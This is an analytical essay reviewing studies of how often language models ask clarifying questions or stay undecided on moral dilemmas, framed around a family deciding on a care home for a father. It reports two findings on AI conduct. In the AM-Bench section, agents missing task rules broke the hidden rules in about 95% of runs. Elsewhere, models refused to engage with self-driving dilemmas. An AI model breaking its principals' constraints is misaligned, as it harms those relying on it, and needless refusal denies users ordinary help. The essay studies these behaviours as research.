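The penalty for definitive opinions could reflect either respect for open questions or a taste for informative, neutral-sounding text. The first explanation gets some support from the wide approval of balanced political answers, the smaller penalty for disclaimers on controversial topics, and participants' statements that multiple viewpoints were important to them. But if raters mainly wanted the question left open, they would probably reward responses for presenting both sides, and the measured effect is zero. The small loss for follow-up questions also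 doesn't suggest that raters care much about being consulted. The results fit a taste for informative, neutral-sounding text at least as well as they fit respect for open questions.

These readings lead to different predictions about the care-home request. One balanced reply might explain the risk of another fall, the father's attachment to his home and the help a daily carer could provide. A second version adds, "If he understands the risks, this is his decision. Has he said what help he would accept?" Raters who respect open questions should prefer the second version, or at least rate it no lower. Raters who like balance for its own sake might find the addition unnecessary or object that it takes the father's side.

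They would have a point, because telling the family who should decide is a moral position. But the shorter reply also implies one, because listing considerations for the son or daughter to weigh treats them as the person who decides. Its neutral tone makes this easy to miss. Training on PRISM-style ratings could produce a model whose replies avoid stating verdicts but still imply whose view counts.

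Neither dataset has a feature that records whether a response refers a decision to anyone. Researchers could find out what raters want by having them compare the two versions, first for someone else's decision and then for one of their own. They could also ask people in the father's position, whom none of these datasets represents.

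## What tests of models' reluctance to ask count

If raters' choices discourage questions, models trained on those choices should rarely ask them. In short tests, most models do rarely ask, even when a request could mean several things. But these tests nearly always count only questions about a fact or an intention that the user could supply in one reply. We can't infer from a model's score on them whether it would leave a moral decision to the people it concerns.

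### Recognising an ambiguous question and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Google search questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models answered the questions in one task and, in another, judged whether each question was ambiguous, using a definition in the prompt. A small model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each response from the first task as an answer, a refusal, a clarifying question, or more than one of these.

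The table shows six of the ten models, working without any reference passages.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called unambiguous questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
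| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't indicate this in their responses.

The second column suggests that the models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than this implies. GPT-4o labeled 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the unambiguous ones and 65% of those that had been rewritten to leave only one reading. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. If these models had asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, many of their requests would have been unnecessary.

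Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for unambiguous questions than for ambiguous ones, so its 5% rate doesn't show that it noticed the ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification of ambiguous questions less than half as often as Haiku did, but it almost never asked for clarification of unambiguous ones.

The labels are also unreliable for rates this low. GPT-5-nano's labels show GPT-4.1 answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, asking for clarification on about 0.3% and refusing none. About 99% of its responses should therefore count as answers without a question or refusal, but GPT-5-nano put only 91.7% in that category. Even if all the responses missing from that category contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than a tenth of the time. Asking was clearly rare, but differences of a point or two between models mean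 little.

Su and Cardie told GPT-5-nano to label any substantive answer "answered", including a guess or an uncertain one. A reply naming the actresses from all three *Annie* films would get the same label as a reply naming one, so the labels can't be used to measure how often models hedged or covered several interpretations. The researchers also asked the models being tested to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions.

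Adding Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. The share of ambiguous questions that drew a request for clarification fell from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has several. The same could happen when an assistant searches the web before replying.

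### Results for newer models

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. (The paper's text lists Claude 3.5 models, but one of its tables lists Claude 4.5 models.) In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested some models from 2026, which also rarely asked. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, and GLM-5 on 0.9%.

Newer models also asked rarely about the researchers' own incomplete requests to an assistant.

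| Model | Asked when the aim was unclear | Asked when details were missing too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The researchers counted a question as the correct response to every incomplete request, which seems too strict. In one of their examples, "summarize this article" becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." Most people would guess that the user wants a summary, so a model that writes one is probably right to do so. The model has much more reason to ask when more of the request is deleted, leaving only "Help me work on this article".

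A high rate of asking can mislead too. After training, Gemma3-27B asked for clarification on about 34% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, up from 1%. But its F1 score, which combines the share of ambiguous questions it asked about with the share of its clarifying questions that were warranted, was 44.7%. That implies that only about 64% of its clarifying questions concerned ambiguous requests, when asking at random would give roughly 60%. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes another training method, therefore reports both how often models ask and how accurately they decide when to ask. Methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in accuracy.

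Some models ask much more often when they work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave three models workplace tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. In 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 is a slightly older model in the same family as GPT-5.4, which asked about at most 11% of the incomplete chat requests. The difference could easily come from the tool and the longer tasks.

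The two models that asked did so late, on average 43% and 50% of the way through. In a separate experiment on other agent tasks, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at set points. Agents that learned the missing goal after 10% of the usual number of steps succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. When agents learned it after 30% of the steps, the figure was 50%. Late questions still count as asking, even though they may not help much.

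### What agents ask about

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of information that was unclear. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote six incomplete versions of each. Five models, including two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, tried every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input).

| What was unclear | Asked when the wording was ambiguous | Asked when the information was missing |
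|---|---|---|
| The goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| The context, such as which data source to use | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| The constraints, such as which data is off limits | 5.8% | 4.9% |

How often models asked questions depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six versions, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs in the other three. A model's rate of asking therefore can't be treated as a fixed trait it acquired from raters.

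Agents asked least about constraints, the category closest to asking permission. When the rules were missing, they completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke the hidden rules in about 95% of runs. This is worrying for anyone who relies on an agent to check before acting. But the agents often had little sign that a rule existed, whereas the conflict in the care-home request is explicit: the father refuses to leave. The missing rules were also real, and whoever set them could have stated them in a sentence.

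Some evidence also comes from everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The comparison doesn't show how many of those questions were necessary, or how many necessary ones the agent failed to ask. Still, it's a reason not to assume that models that rarely ask about trivia also rarely ask about other things.

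### Mathematics problems with a missing premise

A model can often guess what a vague request means. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes guessing harder to justify by removing information that the answer depends on. In one example, a user asks how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy for a living room 6 metres long but doesn't give the room's width, so the number can't be calculated.

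The researchers created 1,311 incomplete problems from two public collections and tested five reasoning models from 2025 or earlier, including DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini. When the prompt contained only the problem, the models asked for information on 19–34% of problems with a missing premise, depending on the model and the collection. When the prompt also included permission to ask, they did so on 44–56%. With either prompt, they asked on no more than about 8% of complete problems. These models were therefore much better at asking when necessary than Claude 3.5 Haiku was on trivia, but they still often failed to ask when they needed information.

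Other problems had no goal, such as "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute." When DeepSeek R1 saw only the problem, it asked for clarification just 3–4% of the time. When it was told it could ask, it did so about half the time. This suggests that it normally assumed there was a goal, even though it could often detect that there wasn't.

The scoring counted only questions. A model could answer the tile request with "You need ten tiles for every 60 centimetres of width", which is correct and tells the user what to measure, but it would still count as a failure to ask. Many good responses to incomplete requests also help the user without asking a question, including multi-view answers that say what to do in each case.

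### Whether preference training causes the reluctance

Several of these studies attribute the reluctance to training. Su and Cardie argue that models don't express their uncertainty because raters reward answers, but they didn't measure any rewards or compare models before and after training. Zhang, Bao and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5-27B asked far more often when a prompt encouraged questions. This shows that the model could ask, but it doesn't explain why it usually didn't.

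Training without raters may also discourage questions. Huang, Qin and colleagues found that training models on long step-by-step reasoning can make them less likely to ask for information.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, did compare models before and after preference training. They studied three ways in which speakers check or signal understanding:

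- clarifying questions, such as "Did you mean...?"
- follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood
- acknowledgments, such as "I see"

The study used 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own next message based on the conversation so far. GPT-4 then classified both the human's message and the model's. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one of the three behaviours. In emotional support, GPT-3.5 never asked a clarifying question, while human supporters did in 3.1% of their turns. In English lessons, the figures were 0.6% for the model and 3.8% for the teachers.

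The human figures show that people don't ask clarifying questions very often either. A model that asks in 4% of its turns might ask about as often as a good teacher, if it picks the right moments.

The researchers then tested small open models on the emotional-support conversations. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by a language model. For this they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. They also tested versions of Llama 7B that others had trained on human feedback, including HH-RLHF. Some of these used DPO and others used PPO, the older method, which does need a reward model. The table shows the share of messages with each behaviour.

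| | Mistral before | Mistral after DPO | Llama before | Llama after DPO | Llama after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Follow-up question | 20.0% | 16.0% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.1% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 14.1% |

Follow-up questions became rarer in all three cases, but the share of clarifying questions rose in two and barely fell in the third. The numbers are too small to support a claim in either direction, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a reluctance to clarify than people might assume from the paper's overall conclusion.

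The evidence on timing is stronger. Shaikh and colleagues measured whether models used each behaviour at the same points as the human supporters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For clarifying questions, Llama's agreement fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after DPO and 0.07 after PPO. Mistral's agreement tended to fall as preference training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 for clarifying questions. Preference training seems to have made these models worse at choosing when to ask, though the estimates are rough because there were so few clarifying questions.

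The UltraFeedback data may explain models' reluctance to ask. Questions of any kind appeared in 18.4% of the rejected responses and 13.8% of the preferred ones, so about 57% of the responses containing a question were rejected. That is close to the margin against uncertainty and deflection in HH-RLHF. But an automated judge made these choices, and Shaikh and colleagues didn't check whether the responses with questions were worse in other ways.

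Instructions didn't fix the timing of GPT-3.5's questions. When the researchers told the model to clarify, follow up and acknowledge where appropriate, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of its messages to 42.3%, above the human rate of 27.9%. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but their timing matched that of the human supporters no better than chance.

A more direct test of the cause would change only the recorded choices about clarifying questions, retrain the model and measure how often it asks clarifying questions when given the same requests. Movva and colleagues did something similar for refusals in Chatbot Arena, using a reward model. None of the studies described here did this for clarifying questions. The models that Shaikh and colleagues trained are also now several generations old.

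### What is missing and who could supply it

The table compares what these tests measure, with the value conflict in the care-home request as the last row.

| Test | What is missing | Who has it | What counts as asking | Is there a correct answer afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | The intended reading of a trivia question | The user | Any clarifying question, even alongside an answer | Yes, one or more for each reading |
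| Zhang, Bao and colleagues | The user's aim, or the aim and details | A simulated user with the full request | A first response that asks before answering | Partly: a list of what the answer should cover |
| Gulati and colleagues | The goal or an input of a workplace task | A simulated user | At least one use of the asking tool | Yes, a check of the finished task |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | The goal, context or rules of a computer task | Whoever set the task, though nobody replies | An explicit request for information or permission | Yes, checks of the result and the rules |
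| Huang, Qin and colleagues | A premise or the goal of a mathematics problem | The user | A response that raises a question | Yes, the original solution |
| Shaikh and colleagues | What the other speaker meant | The other speaker | A message whose main purpose is to clarify | No: the comparison is with what a person did |
| Value conflict in the care-home request | How to weigh the father's safety against his freedom | Nobody has an agreed answer | Not tested | No |

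In the first five tests, the researchers started with a complete request or a set of known readings, so they knew what a good question should uncover. *ClarEval* (2026), a similar test for coding agents, covers missing goals, missing premises and ambiguous terms, as when a model asks whether "organize" means sorting a list. Su and Cardie sorted the ambiguities in their trivia into six types (time, identity, version, scope, wording and place), none of which concerns what someone ought to do.

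Shaikh and colleagues' emotional-support conversations are the closest match to the care-home request, because they often concern personal problems with no correct solution. Even in these conversations, though, a clarifying question checks what the other person meant. When a supporter asks "You had to deal with a partner cheating, is that right?", the other person already knows the answer.

In medicine, a missing fact can be harder to get. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates requests with an unclear meaning from clear requests that lack facts about the case. A doctor might have to question the patient, order a test or wait for a clinical study to get those facts. Estimating the father's risk of another fall might likewise take a professional assessment. Even when the facts are hard to establish, somebody can say what evidence would help. But people who agree on all the evidence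 about his falls can still disagree about whether to move him.

Developers also have good reasons to favour questions that users can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model for software tasks to prefer questions that were both relevant and answerable. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, which a programmer would probably welcome. But a model trained to prefer answerable questions could learn not to ask a family "If he understands the risks, should his wishes settle it?", which they might be unable to answer but still need to think about.

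### Asking a question and leaving a decision open

Two imaginary models are given the care-home request. The first asks, "Does his doctor think he can still make this decision himself?" The user says yes. The model then replies, "Move him anyway. His safety comes first." This model would do well on a test that counts clarifying questions, because it asked a relevant question before answering and got useful information, but it also settled the moral question against the wishes of a man who can decide for himself.

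The second model's response contains no questions, so its rate of asking is zero. The response gives the arguments for safety and for independence, and describes the decision as the father's if he understands the risks. GPT-5-nano, following Su and Cardie's instructions, would probably label both this response and "Yes. Start arranging the move now." as answers.

The two habits could still be related, since a model that always guesses what users mean might also guess which values they hold to avoid leaving the request unresolved. But a model could also answer ambiguous trivia without hesitation and still refuse to take sides on abortion. A question like "Who played Annie?" gives little sign that it has several answers, while a dispute about abortion or a parent's care is much easier to notice. Developers also give models specific guidance on contested subjects, and PRISM's raters disliked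 firm opinions. None of these studies measured both behaviours in the same models, so they can't show whether the two are correlated.

Some scoring methods would even discourage the questions that matter most in the care-home case. Zhang, Bao and colleagues' simulated user has a list of missing items and reveals one only when the model's question matches it. Otherwise, it gives an uninformative reply. The right balance between safety and freedom can't be an item on that list, so a model that asked "Whose wishes should count most?" would match nothing, use up a turn and gain no credit.

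Researchers could instead label which requests a model should leave open, but people would disagree about some of those labels too. Moral tests that include an "undecided" option avoid part of this problem, because researchers can record whether a model takes a side without first deciding which side is correct.

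## Kidney allocation: tests that let a model stay undecided

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked eight language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. The models used the coin far less often than people did. All eight were finished chat models, so preference training might be the cause, but the study didn't compare any of them before and after that training.

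### How often people and models flipped the coin

The human figures come from an earlier survey, *Indecision Modeling* (2020), by McElfresh, Chan and colleagues. It described each patient by age, number of dependent children, and drinks per day before diagnosis. For example, Patient A might be 18 and Patient B 32, where neither had children or drank. Participants read that the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year. One group of 60 had to pick a patient from each of 15 pairs, while another group of 62 could also choose "flip a coin".

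The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 decisions, or 30%. The share ranged from 11% to 56%, depending on the pair.

Dickerson and colleagues put 14 of these pairs to each model 60 times, with the model's earlier answers still in view. They plot the models' rates without giving exact numbers, but report that the models chose the coin very rarely. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people did. The researchers also changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B never chose the coin at either a low or a high temperature. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose it at the high temperature, but they were often producing gibberish at that setting.

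Access to their earlier answers may have made some models more decisive. When the researchers asked each question separately, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the coin flip for two pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama did so for one such pair.

Sixty runs of one model also aren't equivalent to 60 people. A model that never flips the coin is more like one person who never does, and such people aren't rare. In a larger survey by McElfresh and colleagues, 26 of 132 participants never used the coin in 40 decisions. Nearly all the models, however, resembled this fifth of the participants.

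### What indecision can mean

People seem to flip a coin for reasons besides finding the two patients equally deserving. If that were the only reason, those who flipped would split evenly when forced to choose. For one pair, 54 of the 60 people without a coin option (90%) picked the same patient. Of the 62 people who could flip a coin, 22 picked that patient, 5 picked the other and 35 flipped. Dividing the 35 evenly gives that patient only 64%, and leaving them out gives 81%. This is only one pair, but McElfresh and colleagues statistically rejected both ways of treating coin flips across all 15 pairs.

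Preference data could hide indecision in the same way when raters can't record a tie.

The researchers then tested several explanations on the larger survey. Each explanation is a rule that uses u, the value a person places on giving a patient the kidney, and a threshold, λ. Suppose someone's u is 9 for Patient A and 5 for Patient B. If they flip a coin only when the gap between the two values is below 2, they will choose A. If they flip whenever both values are above 4, they will flip here, even though they value A more.

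The table covers the 106 people who used the coin at least once. For each rule, it shows how many of them the rule fitted best and the matching option that Dickerson and colleagues later offered to models in place of the coin.

| Reason for indecision | Undecided when | People fitted best | Option offered to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little difference | The gap in u is below λ | 29 | "Both patients are too similar" |
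| Both deserving | Both values of u are above λ | 22 | "Both patients deserve the kidney" |
| Neither deserving | Both values of u are below λ | 8 | "Neither patient deserves the kidney" |
| Large difference | The gap in u is above λ | 11 | None |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better by at least λ on every feature | 0 | None |
| Missing facts | Not tested | Not tested | "I need more information" |

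General statistical models that give no reason for indecision fitted the other 36 people best.

Of these reasons, conflict most closely matches the care-home request. The conflict rule wasn't the best fit for any participant, but such conflicts could still make people hesitate. The rule is strict, the researchers present it as one example of several possible rules, and they fitted it to only 20 choices per person. Still, the coin flips in this survey may not be a good guide to how people would respond to the father's case.

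People may also want someone or something else to take responsibility. McElfresh and colleagues cite psychological research in which people facing moral choices didn't want to "play god". Flipping a coin can spare them from choosing between two strangers, but it settles the matter at once. In the care-home case, the father himself could take responsibility. None of the options offered to models lets them refer a decision to the person it affects.

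Models rarely used any of the four alternative wordings, though the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash were undecided. "I need more information" is the closest to a clarifying question, but ignoring it isn't clearly a mistake, because the model is instructed to choose and nobody is there to supply more facts. The survey offered people only the coin, so there is no human figure for comparison.

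### Teaching models to be undecided

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices from the larger survey, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on the remaining ten choices per person. Before fine-tuning, none of the models expressed indecision. Afterwards, they expressed it in a substantial fraction of cases, and their accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 41–46% to 56–66%.

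The models were still poor at predicting when someone would flip the coin. In more than 60% of their undecided responses, the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt described the patients but not the person choosing, so the models couldn't tell a habitual coin-flipper from someone who always picks a patient. If people flipped in 30% of cases, as in the smaller survey, a model that flipped at random would be wrong in 70% of its flips.

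Examples in the prompt helped even less. Showing eight models 20 of one person's earlier decisions changed their accuracy on that person's other decisions by between −5 and +7 points. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 71% accuracy.

Fine-tuning therefore made models undecided more often, but it didn't make them good at judging when people would be undecided. This result doesn't show that preference training had made the models decisive, because most of them were already chat versions before fine-tuning.

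### "Equal" and "depends" as options

Models can also be undecided very often. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models two neutral options: that both choices are equal, or that it depends and the model can't decide. They first asked the models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority. They then presented 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system, such as one monitoring a clinical trial, and has to choose between two actions.

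| Test | Neutral options | How often respondents used them |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney pairs, people | "Flip a coin" | 30% |
| Kidney pairs, eight models | "Flip a coin", or one of four other wordings | Rarely |
| Pairs of abstract values, 24 models | "Equal" and "depends" | 48–100%, depending on the model |
| Dilemmas for an AI system, the same 24 models | "Equal" and "depends" | From a minority of cases for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 to nearly all for versions of Mistral's 8B model |
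| Any of these with a forced choice | None | Never, by design |

The tests differ in their questions and models as well as their options, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But it shows that a low rate of coin flips doesn't mean a model is generally unwilling to stay undecided. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to almost any abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, and people might give it as often as the models do, though Mahajan and colleagues didn't test people.

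The neutral answers to the abstract questions seem to carry some information. The researchers ranked each model's values using only its firm answers, then compared this ranking with its forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the abstract questions also forced a choice and about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers, apparently because the neutral option filtered out weak preferences. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made too few firm choices to give a reliable ranking.

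But a high neutral rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because a model that answers "depends" every time isn't separating hard cases from easy ones. Some of the differences could also come from how the options were presented, since the neutral ones always came last. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

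### What a menu of options leaves out

These tests include "depends" in a list of options, which a family asking about a care home for their father wouldn't give the model. They therefore can't show whether a model would raise doubts on its own, ask about the father's wishes or leave the decision to him. The tests of missing facts in the previous section do record questions that models ask unprompted.

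Models may also be less willing to settle moral questions in conversation than their coin flips suggest. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused to engage with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, models sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and researchers then asked them again to pick an option. Repeating the request removes such replies from the results.

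The kidney study and *Mind the Gap* measured what models choose, but no rater or reward model scored the responses, so neither study shows what training would reward. Raters might have preferred "flip a coin" to a firm choice, especially since PRISM's raters liked neutral language on contested topics.

### Before and after preference training

Preference training could plausibly make models more decisive by turning a slight preference for one patient, such as 55 to 45, into a near-certain choice. But example answers written for fine-tuning may also have taught the models to choose, or the models may simply have followed the instruction to pick an option. Most of the models in *Mind the Gap* were finished assistants, yet some took a neutral option nearly every time, so preference training evidently doesn't make every model decisive.

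Comparing the same model before and after preference training would be better evidence. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for four open models. Each was tested after training on example answers and again after DPO, the preference-training method described in the previous section. The test used 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups.

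The researchers scored each model from 0, if it always saved a single person over a larger group, to 1, if it always saved the larger group. DPO raised the score for all four models. Instella 3B went from 0.50 to 0.62, OLMo 2 13B from 0.59 to 0.65 and Tülu 3 70B from 0.80 to 0.88. Random choices would produce a score of 0.50, so Instella became more consistent in favouring the larger group. The score doesn't measure indecision, because the prompt required a choice and the researchers repeated it up to ten times if a model refused or used the wrong format.

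Base models, which have not been fine-tuned, are harder to test because they may not follow instructions. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) compared three of them with their fine-tuned versions on everyday dilemmas with two options. The Llama 2 70B base model answered "Action 1" to all 30 dilemmas in a trial, and the Mixtral base model repeated the question. Only the Llama 3 70B base model could do the task. If the test had counted every failure to choose as indecision, Mixtral would have looked extremely undecided, when it had only failed to answer.

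Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a different effect that may come from fine-tuning. Most of their models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so reversing the question could reverse their advice. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should I move my father into a care home?" and to "Should I let him stay at home?" Each answer sounds decisive, but together they show no settled view. Based on a comparison of models with and without fine-tuning for chat, the abstract attributes the bias to that fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning usually includes example answers as well as preference training, so the comparison doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the bias.

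*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how seven base models and their fine-tuned versions represent moral language internally. The base models already distinguished five kinds of moral concern, and later training altered these distinctions. The study did not examine whether models stay undecided.

No published study seems to have measured how often a model stays undecided on moral dilemmas before and after preference training, so it's unclear whether raters caused the gap between people and models in the kidney study.

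The models that Samway and colleagues used would allow a direct test, because their developers have released versions from before and after preference training. Researchers could give both versions the kidney pairs with and without the option to flip a coin, then the care-home request with no answer options. If preference training reduced coin flips but left the open-ended replies unchanged, the kidney result would be a poor guide to how models advise families.
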